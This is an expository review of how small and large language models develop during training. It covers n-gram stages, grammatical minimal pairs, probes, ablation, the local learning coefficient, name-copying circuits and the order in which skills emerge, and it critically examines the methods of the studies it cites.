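Correlation is a weaker test than divergence because it ignores constant differences. In the three-token language, every token that occurs is twice as likely under the bigram probabilities as under the overall frequencies (0.8 and 0.4 for b after a, for example). The two sets of surprisals therefore always differ by exactly one bit, and their correlation is 1, even though the losses are 0.250 and 0.943. The effect is weaker in ordinary text, but a model that correlates highly with a unigram model may still have learned to use context.

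The samples from step 1,000 confirm that the stages overlap. The models resembled the unigram model most at about this point, yet they kept writing "of the first", which a unigram model at a temperature of 0.3 would hardly ever produce. They had evidently learned some common phrases while most of their predictions still followed overall frequency. The peaks in resemblance indicate which statistics dominate on average.

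### Single tokens across five runs

The average loss in these runs fell smoothly, but the surprisal of individual tokens often jumped up or down. Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal over training and compared the curves between runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves were. Since the runs saw the data in different orders, the text in a particular batch can't explain most of the jumps. Some change that happens at a similar point in every run must cause them, but surprisal alone isn't enough to identify it.

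The runs were most alike when they most resembled the unigram model. They then diverged slightly until they approached the 5-gram stage, and became more alike again for the rest of training. Despite this divergence, the correlation between any two runs stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000.

Chang and colleagues also measured when a model learned each token. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the step, on a logarithmic scale, at which the fitted curve had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. Token frequency alone explained 76 per cent of the variation in this measure, and the token's 5-gram probability added almost nothing. For later increases in surprisal, which they call forgetting, the 5-gram probability mattered more than frequency.

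The measures of acquisition and forgetting can both be misleading. Of 122 tokens that seemed to be learned very early despite very low 5-gram probabilities, 96 per cent never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent. Their surprisal fell slightly at the start, and a token counted as acquired once its surprisal was halfway down, however small the fall. "Forgetting" can also occur while a model's predictions improve overall. For example, one test passage describes a tool called fastlane and breaks off after "so fast", where the next token is "lane". A model that learns what usually follows "so fast" in English may give "lane" a lower probability.

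The timing of the stages also depends on the training settings. In these runs the learning rate rose over the first 10,000 steps, and it was only about a tenth of its maximum when the unigram peak came. Raising it faster might well have moved the peak earlier.

### Minimal pairs and errors that last

Researchers can test one point of grammar at a time with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in that point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Testing the same pairs at every checkpoint produces a learning curve.

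In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) tested a language model during training on BLiMP, a collection of 67 classes of minimal pairs. Each class has 1,000 pairs, and each pair contains a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The model had the architecture of OPT-125M, a transformer from Meta, and learned from a corpus of 100 million words. They compared sentences by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, and sorted the classes by whether the grammatical sentences had the lower total perplexity early and late in training. They also used two statistical methods to estimate when the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences changed.

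| Course of learning | Classes | Average step of change, first method | Average step of change, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

No class went from correct to wrong. Manna and colleagues conclude that many of the model's grammatical preferences become fixed around steps 5,000 to 7,000 of 30,800, including wrong ones that later training does not correct.

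The evidence for such a critical period is thin. In the group that was correct throughout, the first method puts the change anywhere from step 350 to step 30,000, a spread that the averages don't show. For the classes that the model learned late, the two methods differ by more than 13,000 steps. Manna and colleagues prefer the first method partly because it separates the groups more clearly, but that doesn't show that its dates are right.

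Adding up perplexities can also misclassify a class. Suppose that in nine pairs the good sentence has a perplexity of 50 and the bad one 100, while in a tenth pair the good sentence has 2,000 and the bad one 500. The model is right about nine pairs out of ten, but the totals are 2,450 for the good sentences and 1,400 for the bad ones, so the class counts as wrong. The model was getting one of the 24 "wrong" classes right by the last five checkpoints.

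It is also unclear whether the remaining errors would have lasted. The published settings increase the learning rate over the first 32,000 steps, but the last checkpoint is from step 30,800. If both numbers are correct, the rate was still rising when training stopped. The results come from only one seed, and the final model was less accurate on average than even the 5-gram model in the original BLiMP study. An earlier study by Bunzeck and Zarrieß, which Manna and colleagues discuss, found U-shaped curves among ten models, so some preferences do get worse before they improve.

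### Do bigrams cause the lasting errors?

Manna and colleagues suggest that some bigrams mislead the model early in training. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does in a large corpus of American English. A model that relied on adjacent words would assign the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability.

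The researchers checked this explanation by hand. After setting aside classes with very small gaps or poorly matched sentences, they judged that bigrams or slightly longer sequences predicted the model's preference in 12 of 14 wrong classes and all 30 correct ones. In one poorly matched class, "Robert has saluted" is paired with "Robert has gone to", and the ungrammatical sentence has an advantage because its words are much more common. But the researchers made their judgements with the classes already sorted by outcome, and they had not yet run a bigram model on the pairs.

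Even a perfect match could have another explanation. The classes in which bigrams mislead are often those in which the correct choice depends on a distant word. The model may fail them because it never learned the distant relation, rather than because an early preference persisted. An experiment could test this by removing the misleading word pairs from the first part of training and restoring them later. If early bigrams cause the lasting errors, the model should then make fewer of these errors.

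A model can match bigram predictions without computing bigrams. In the three-token language, it could ignore the current token and use only the one before it. If that earlier token is b or c, the current one must be a, so the next is b with probability 0.8 or c with probability 0.2. If the earlier token is a, the next must also be a. From the second token onwards, these predictions match a bigram model's exactly unless the text breaks the language's rules. After "aa", for example, a bigram model predicts b or c, while the other model predicts a third a. Internal measurements can also distinguish the two.

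### A protocol for a small model

Anyone with a laptop and a character model like Bhatia's could avoid most of these problems:

1. Set aside a tenth of the text. Build unigram, bigram and trigram tables from the rest, adding a small amount to every count so that no probability is zero. Measure the loss of each table on the held-out text, and calculate the logarithm of the vocabulary size for uniform guessing.
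2. Choose the prompts, minimal pairs and temperature before training. Take at least 20 prompts at random from the held-out text, and use a temperature of 1.
3. Save checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because predictions change fastest at the beginning. Note the learning rate and the number of tokens seen at each one.
4. At every checkpoint, measure the held-out loss and the divergence between the model's predictions and those of each table, at the same positions.
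5. Add contexts in which the tables disagree, including some that never occur in the training text.
6. Generate text from the tables as well as from the model. Count the same features in both, such as double spaces, real words and repeated phrases.
7. Repeat the training with at least five seeds, and report how many runs show each stage and how much its timing varies.

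## What saved checkpoints show inside small models

Internal measurements can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same predictions. A researcher can examine the model's internal vectors and attention, or switch off parts of the model, and repeat the same test at each checkpoint.

### Probes, attention scores and ablation

The simplest probes use one neuron and a threshold. If a neuron's activation is usually above 2 on German text and below 2 on English text, a probe can distinguish the two languages by checking whether the activation is above 2. The probe's accuracy at successive checkpoints shows when the neuron began to carry that information.

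An attention score measures how closely a head's attention matches a chosen pattern. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used one to find previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on. They generated 10,000 sequences of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended from the last token to the one before it. The score does not measure what the head then adds to the residual stream, which could be close to nothing.

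Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can do too much damage. Suppose its activation averages 3 on English text and 5 on German text, and later layers have adapted to a value of at least 3. Setting it to zero would then disrupt how the model processes both languages. Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its English average of 3, which removes only what distinguishes German. If ablation has little effect, the neuron may still carry useful information, because another component may supply the same information.

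### Comparing vectors whose coordinates drift

A probe fitted at one checkpoint can fail at another. Suppose the embeddings of tokens a and b are (1, 0) and (0, 1) at one checkpoint, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) at a later one. The whole space has turned by 90 degrees. A probe that recognises a by a large first coordinate now fails, although the two tokens are as easy to tell apart as before.

Researchers can train a new probe at each checkpoint. These probes show whether the information is present, but not whether it has stayed in the same place. Researchers can also compare quantities that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as the dot products between embeddings. If each row of a matrix E is one token's embedding, EEᵀ contains all these dot products.

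Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracks this table in Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion weights. Among the first 256 tokens, the digits and letters formed distinct blocks very early in training, and the pattern changed little afterward. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they cannot show how the blocks formed within the first thousand steps.

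A third option is to fit a map from one checkpoint's vectors to the other's using some of the tokens, then test it on the rest. If a pure rotation predicts the held-out vectors well, the two checkpoints have nearly the same geometry. A more flexible map will usually fit better, but it is then harder to tell whether the checkpoints match or the map has compensated for their differences.

### The local learning coefficient

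Probes and attention scores can detect only what the researcher has thought to look for. Researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in neural networks during training, also use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which they can measure without guessing what structure to look for. The LLC is lower when more directions in weight space leave the loss almost unchanged.

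The definition starts with the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than at the current one. As ε approaches zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. If the loss rises as w² when a weight moves by w, the weight has to stay between −√ε and √ε. That range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the weight contributes 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises as w⁴, the contribution is 1/4, and a weight that has no effect contributes nothing. A model with one weight of each kind has an LLC of 3/4.

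The LLC is something like a count of the weights the model effectively uses, which is why Hoogland and colleagues also treat it as a measure of the model's complexity. It does not measure how steep the valley is, since a loss of 100w² also contributes 1/2.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. The usual method starts at a checkpoint and takes many small gradient steps with added noise, while an extra term pulls the weights back towards that checkpoint. The LLC estimate is proportional to the average loss over these steps minus the loss at the checkpoint. If the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, the noise raises the loss only slightly and the estimate is low. For the two-layer language model, repeating this at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

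Bayesian statistics gives a reason to expect changes in the LLC to mark stages. With n examples, the favoured region of weight space is roughly the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its LLC is 100 lower. The formula favours this simpler solution up to about 117,000 examples, and the more accurate one after that. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy for ordinary training.

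### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with about 3 million weights, two attention layers and no feedforward layers. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and learned from part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The LLC curve levelled off at four points, which divided training into five stages.

| Training steps | Main change |
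|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
| 900–6,500 | The model learns common longer n-grams and starts to use its position vectors |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The model's predictions came closest to the corpus bigrams near step 900, when their cross-entropy with the bigram table was 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. Until then, setting the position vectors to zero barely changed the loss. Afterwards, it raised the loss by increasing amounts, as one would expect once the predictions depend on which token came two places back.

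The "common n-grams" of the second stage are mostly words and parts of words rather than phrases. Hoogland and colleagues split entries from GPT-2's vocabulary using their own smaller one, which turns "Linux" into L/in/ux and "Supreme" into S/up/reme. They then compared the loss on the last piece with the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. The model improved much more on these last pieces than on text in general.

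During the same stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that one reads from the directions in the residual stream to which the other writes. If W is the matrix that determines what the first-layer head writes, and M is the matrix with which the second-layer head compares queries and keys, their composition score is

‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the first head writes only along directions that M ignores, the score is 0.

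Hoogland and colleagues conclude that training laid the foundations of the circuit before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. That is true of the induction behaviour, which came later, but not of outputs and attention in general, because the model was already learning n-grams in this stage and some first-layer heads had begun to attend more to the previous token. Overlapping weights also do not prove that the connection affected predictions at the time. Ablating the connection at those checkpoints would test whether it did.

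Previous-token attention then rose in two first-layer heads, and induction-like attention rose later in two second-layer heads. By step 17,000, the model had become better at predicting the pieces of "Dursley" (D/urs/ley) after the name had appeared once in a passage.

This order differs from the one in the experiments on invented data, where training built the circuit from the output back towards the input. In those tasks, attending to the previous token didn't help until the rest of the circuit could use the result. In ordinary text, it also helps predict trigrams, so a previous-token head can develop before an induction head exists to use it.

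### How much depends on the method

To find the stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and looked for points where its slope was zero or close to zero. They list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for "close to zero", and whether to measure the slope against the number of steps or its logarithm. The logarithmic slope equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same steps. But a slight ordinary slope at step 10,000 gives a logarithmic slope ten times as large as the same ordinary slope would at step 1,000.

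With these choices fixed, the first four stages appeared in all five seeds, but three seeds split the fifth stage into two. The boundaries are therefore reasonably repeatable for this model and procedure, at least early in training.

More fundamentally, the LLC applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained model has not reached. The sampling steps could move towards lower loss, making the estimate too low or even negative. A strong restoring term prevented this, but Hoogland and colleagues leave open why the resulting estimates look sensible. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that the standard sampling method can also produce plausible but inaccurate values for single attention heads without obvious warning. A version that rescales each step gave more stable curves and failed visibly when the steps were too large.

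The settings also complicate comparisons between parts of a model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) adjusted them by hand, with a restoring term about eight times as strong for the full model as for one head. Some of the difference between the full-model and single-head estimates may therefore come from the settings.

Barez and colleagues object that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers find a change in the curve after training and match it to an event they already know about, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. The usual theories also do not explain why the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, because they describe models that become more complex as they learn.

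Still, the LLC can help researchers notice parts of training that other measures miss. Barez and colleagues describe later work that estimated it for individual heads in a two-layer model. Heads with the same role had similar LLC curves, even though calculating the LLC doesn't require specifying roles in advance. The analysis also found a previously unknown group of heads that handle common token sequences, including ones with gaps.

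### A German neuron and the trigrams that came to depend on it

Pythia-70M has a neuron in one of its middle layers that responds to German text. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found that in the finished model this neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens and enables neurons in later layers to recognise and continue particular German trigrams.

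They separated these effects by running the model twice. To measure the direct effect, they set the neuron to its average value on English text but kept the later components' outputs at their normal values. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron unchanged and set the later components' outputs to what they would have been without it.

The two parts of the mechanism appeared at about the same time but did not yet work together:

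- Around checkpoint 10, the model learned to predict nearly all of the 189 German trigrams in the test.
- By checkpoint 13, the neuron could separate German from English with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. By checkpoint 30, the score was 0.97.
- Before checkpoint 30, ablating the neuron made almost no difference to the trigrams. The damage then grew gradually, until ablation more than doubled their loss.

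If these numbers follow the order of Pythia's released checkpoints, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 30 is step 20,000. The checkpoints' step numbers double up to 512 and then increase by 1,000 from step 1,000 onwards, so equal distances on a plot of checkpoint numbers do not represent equal amounts of training. Quirke and colleagues think so much may have changed around checkpoint 10 partly because the learning rate was still rising at the start.

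They call the result a second-order circuit because it combines parts that already existed. The neuron became a good detector in the first few thousand steps, but ablation shows that the trigram predictions did not depend on it until much later. A probe would have dated the mechanism to the earlier point.

The model's predictions of these trigrams hardly improved as the dependence grew, so it is unclear what the model gained. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the German neuron keeps unrelated text from partly activating the trigram detectors. If so, the benefit would appear mainly on other text. They selected trigrams for which the neuron matters a lot, so the strong dependence at the end of training does not apply to German n-grams in general.

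Many other German neurons were short-lived. At some point in training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85, but most fell below that score between checkpoints 10 and 15. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

### When copying does harm

An ability can also get worse before it improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and a model that chose between the two names at random would be right half the time. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M was right only 31.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy also fell below 50 per cent in all nine additional training runs, which used different seeds, data orders or starting weights. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

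The measurements for Pythia-160M show how different the mechanism was at the two ends of the process:

| Measurement | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct name minus logit of the repeated name | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| Change in that difference after replacing the internal vectors at the second "John" | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Attention from the suppressing head to the second "John" | 0.9% | 93.4% |
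| The head's direct effect on the logit of "John" | −0.034 | −6.22 |

The most surprising result, in the second row, is that information at the second "John" worsened the early model's predictions but improved the finished model's. Replacing that information with random vectors of the same length had nearly the same effect as replacing it with information from another name, so the change came from removing the original information rather than from inserting another name.

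Dahiya and Blondin traced some of the harm to attention heads that copy names. They selected 21 of the model's 144 heads using separate prompts, then replaced each head's contribution to the final prediction with its average output on prompts without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.804. When they changed the name that these heads received from the first "John", the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that the heads were copying the name they received.

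At step 2,000, the model gave "John" an average probability of 0.0238 and "Mary" 0.0118, a ratio of about two to one. The names occur in the example in the same ratio. This match may be a coincidence, but the preference for "John" resembles the unigram stage in the Markov-chain experiments.

Dahiya and Blondin identified a head in the final model that lowers the logit of the repeated name, then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. The head was almost inactive at step 2,000, but at step 3,000 it directed 84.9 per cent of its attention to the second "John".

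They then copied the head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, closing 35 per cent of the gap to the finished model. The same procedure closed 68 per cent of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41 per cent in Pythia-1B. This is stronger evidence than the matching dates, because it shows that the later changes to the head's weights are enough to reverse many of the early errors.

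The transplant worked without any alignment, so even if the model's coordinates drifted during training, the directions this head reads and writes must already have been partly compatible with their final form. Drift could still explain some of the remaining gap. Other components could also explain some of it, since the finished model was still right 78 per cent of the time when Dahiya and Blondin ablated the head.

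In the early model, copying was already strong while suppression was nearly absent. Someone who saw only the final circuit might wrongly infer that the early model had a weaker version of the same circuit and that its accuracy rose steadily from chance. The experiments do not show why copying developed first. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin suggest changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

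### How the choice of test can change the answer

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) show how much the answer can depend on the intervention. They examined seven language models at eight checkpoints each. At six layers, they split the internal vectors into components and gave each a weight between 0 and 1. They adjusted the weights to keep as little as possible while preserving a chosen target, then put the reduced vectors back into the model.

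| What the reduced vectors had to preserve | Share kept | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original vectors | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.009 |
| Predictions read from the layer through a trained translator | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.014 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.020 |
| The final checkpoint's vectors, through a learned map | 28.6% | 1.006 | 0.093 |

The values are medians. A reconstruction error of 1 is no better than replacing every vector with the average. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original predictions as a fraction of the model's loss.

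In the third row, the vectors are almost unrecognisable but the predictions barely change. This can happen when later layers use only directions in which the vectors vary little. Suppose a layer's vectors vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and later layers use only the second. Keeping only the second direction would discard 99 per cent of the variance but preserve all the useful information, and keeping only the first would do the opposite. A researcher who measured only reconstruction would therefore conclude that the model needs most of each vector, while one who tested only predictions would conclude that it needs very little.

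How a model appears to develop also depends on the method used to split the vectors. Bernas and colleagues replaced the final checkpoint's components with those from earlier checkpoints and measured how much the predictions changed. With two of the four splitting methods, this change shrank from the first checkpoint to the last in all seven models. With the other two, which require some or all of the numbers to be non-negative, it grew in most models. The last point is a special case because it compares the final checkpoint with itself.

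Bernas and colleagues warn against using their results to date when components emerge. They did not define a threshold at which a component becomes sufficient or track individual components from one checkpoint to the next. They also used a single penalty for keeping components, and a different one could change the shares in the table. The reduced vectors may be unlike any that the model normally produces, so part of the change in predictions could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

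Eight checkpoints can also miss an event. Spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 steps, they would be about 20,000 steps apart. Pythia-160M would choose between "Mary" and "John" at chance at the first checkpoint and well above chance at the second, and the dip in accuracy between them would not appear. Even the released checkpoints only place the lowest accuracy between steps 1,000 and 3,000. For a closer view, Dahiya and Blondin used a separately trained model of the same size, with a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip, and found that its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

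## Whether the findings hold in larger models

A finding about a small model can carry over to a large one in three ways. The large model may learn the same things in the same order, use the same mechanism, or reach each stage at the same time, measured in steps, tokens or share of the training run. A finding may carry over in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a large model could learn bigrams before trigrams, as small models do, but learn both much sooner and compute them differently. The evidence is considerably better for a shared order than for a shared mechanism or shared timing.

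### N-grams from 14 million to 12 billion weights

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested whether the order in which models learn n-grams depends on their size, design or data. They examined Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on the Pile, and GPT-2 models with 117 and 345 million weights, trained on OpenWebText. They also trained 18 models of their own, six each of the Pythia transformer, RWKV (a modern recurrent network) and Mamba, which, like a recurrent network, relies on a hidden state instead of attention. Models with the same seed saw the same text at the same steps, whatever their design.

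The study covers 1,418 "model instances", but this counts each checkpoint separately, so there were far fewer independent training runs. Each instance assigned probabilities to about 78,000 words in sentences that don't occur in any of the training corpora. The researchers correlated the logarithms of these probabilities with the logarithms of probabilities computed from n-gram counts.

The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. This order appeared at every model size and in all three designs, matching what Chang and colleagues had found in five runs of one GPT-2 model. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

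From step 80 on, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across designs. This suggests that the order comes mainly from the text and the task of predicting the next token, rather than anything specific to attention. But the RWKV and Mamba models had only 130 to 169 million weights and were trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison between designs doesn't extend to large models.

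### What the 98 per cent leaves out

Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability a model gives each word from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar in meaning it is to the words before it. At its best, the regression explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model.

The fit was best early in training, when frequency had its greatest influence. A model at that stage has learned little else, so frequency unsurprisingly explains most of its behavior. The fit then dropped sharply, especially in the largest models, though the three measures still explained at least half of the variance.

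Even a very good fit can miss the abilities people care about. Suppose the log-probabilities have a variance of 6, and the regression predicts them exactly for 99 per cent of words but is off by 3 nats, a factor of 20 in probability, for the rest. The unexplained variance is 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, so the regression explains 98.5 per cent of the total. If the remaining 1 per cent of words are the answers to arithmetic problems, the regression captures none of the model's arithmetic ability.

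The results fit this concern. The larger Pythia models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the same late phase of training when the three measures explained less of their behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues infer that more complex cues were influencing the predictions, but they can't identify those cues from the regression.

A high correlation between a model's predictions and n-gram predictions does not show that the model computes n-grams, since it can match bigram predictions by other means. The bigram subnetworks found in full-sized transformers are better evidence that small and large models share a mechanism.

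### Do skills appear in the same order?

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied skills rather than n-grams. The team wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each. They defined a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, 80 per cent in the main comparison.

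Tasks emerged in a similar order in different models. When the tasks were ranked by when they emerged in each model, the Spearman correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Copying a string and working out whom a pronoun refers to emerged early. Changing letters to upper or lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, and then translation. Many composite and multi-step tasks came last.

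The composite tasks fit the expected pattern less well. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involve giving a first letter. In the published examples, the simple task is to give the first letter of a sentence, while the composite tasks require the first letter of a single word, so the simple task may have been harder. The model also may not solve a composite task in the two steps that researchers used to build it.

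The agreement between models depends heavily on the definition of emergence. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at half of each model's own best accuracy on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.085. For example, if a large model's best accuracy on a translation task is 90 per cent and a small model's is 20 per cent, their thresholds are 45 and 10 per cent. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that a weak model can pass such a low threshold without being able to do the task.

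But the fixed threshold also has a weakness. If every skill improved steadily throughout training, the hardest ones would still reach 80 per cent last, and the models would agree because the same tasks are hard for both. Tasks that never reach 80 per cent tie for last place, which can add to the agreement when they are the same tasks in both models. The figure of 0.81 is therefore good evidence that models share an order of difficulty, but weaker evidence that they learn skills in separate steps.

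### How well a small model's order predicts a large one's

The correlations for individual pairs allow a direct test of prediction from small models to large ones.

| Smaller model | Correlation with Pythia-12B | Correlation with OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.93 |

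OLMo-2 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its checkpoints. Within each family, agreement improves as the smaller model gets closer in size to the larger one. OLMo-2-1B agrees more closely with Pythia-1.4B (0.92), which was trained on different data, than with OLMo-2-13B (0.72), so in this case a thirteenfold difference in size mattered more than a different corpus.

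These models are still far larger than most toy models. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models with fewer than 410 million weights because those models performed too poorly on the tasks. A model that cannot do a task provides no evidence about when a larger one will learn it, so studies of very small models can show only the early part of the order in which models learn tasks.

The checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which is too sparse to show that early part of training. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within the first few billion tokens. The n-gram study and the skills study therefore mostly describe different periods of training.

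Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. They compared the internal vectors that a model produces while doing each task, and assumed that tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves. For OLMo-2-7B, the predictions were off by 6.8 percentage points on average using all the other tasks, but by 20.8 points using only simple ones. The learning curves of simple tasks were therefore not enough to predict those of composite ones accurately. Each prediction used only learning curves from the same model, so the results don't test whether a small model's curve predicts a large one's.

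### A one-layer mechanism checked in pretrained models

Agreement about order does not establish the mechanism. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain why a linear classifier can often distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors. They worked out a mechanism in a one-layer transformer and then looked for it in large models.

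Each of their training sequences contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a proportion ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. A wrong first attribute is therefore a sign that the second will be random too. When there are many possible attributes, a model that uses this sign can lower its loss on the second attribute by

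−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.693 nats if half the sequences are true, but only 0.056 if 99 per cent are.

The mechanism relies on layer normalization, an operation in most transformers that rescales each internal vector to a standard length:

1. The subject "France" adds a term for "Paris", its correct attribute, and subtracts a term for "France". The attribute "Paris" does the opposite.
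2. After "France, Paris", the terms cancel. After "France, Rome", they don't, so the vector is longer.
3. Normalization divides the vector by its length, which leaves every other component larger after a true pair than after a false one.

Suppose the rest of the vector has a squared length of 2, and the uncancelled terms add 1 to this after a false pair. A component of size 1 then becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one. A linear classifier can detect this difference, and the larger values after true pairs also make the model more confident about the second attribute.

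A one-layer model with ρ = 0.99 memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, but its vectors did not separate true from false sequences until about batch 7,500. Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences about similar facts learned in the same order.

Ravfogel and colleagues then examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model groups of factual statements in which the statements before the last one were either all true or all false, and took three measurements at the last one.

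| Step | Correct completions | Classifier score (AUC) | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true context a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the difference in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are.

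The researchers see something like the two phases, with memorization rising fast and the other two measures rising more slowly, but the evidence for this is weak. At step 5,000, memorization had reached 50 per cent of its final value, and the classifier had covered 45 per cent of the distance from chance to its final score. At step 20,000, the figures were 75 and 77 per cent. Memorization and the classifier's score rose almost together, and the extra uncertainty was initially ahead of both. It kept growing after memorization had nearly levelled off, but only late in training.

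Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a large model's training data. Each fact might still go through both phases, even if averaging across facts blurs them. Tracking individual facts from when the model learns them would test this.

The toy model's mechanism did not carry over to Pythia-6.9B, where the researchers found no evidence that layer normalization separates true from false. Instead, the information became readable gradually over many layers. The toy model did correctly predict a behaviour in Llama-3-8B, which gave the correct completion of a sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones.

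One prediction did not hold even from one toy model to another. A model whose attention was fixed to be spread evenly learned to separate true from false, although all its training sequences were true, but a model that could also learn where to attend did not learn this separation.

### A toy model of changing geometry

In a second case, the comparison began with the large models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions the internal vectors effectively use. If pᵢ is the share of the vectors' variance in direction i, the effective rank is

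exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

It is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and 1.18 when one direction has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each.

In Pythia and OLMo models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, the effective rank fell quickly while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. Pythia's predictions matched the n-gram statistics of its training text more and more closely during the expansion, and the match peaked near the end of that phase. Most of the improvement in answering trivia questions came during the contraction.

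Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model with a softmax. The phases appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Ordinary language models meet both conditions. The model first separated the common tokens, then made more confident predictions about them, and finally fitted in the rare ones by reusing its strongest directions.

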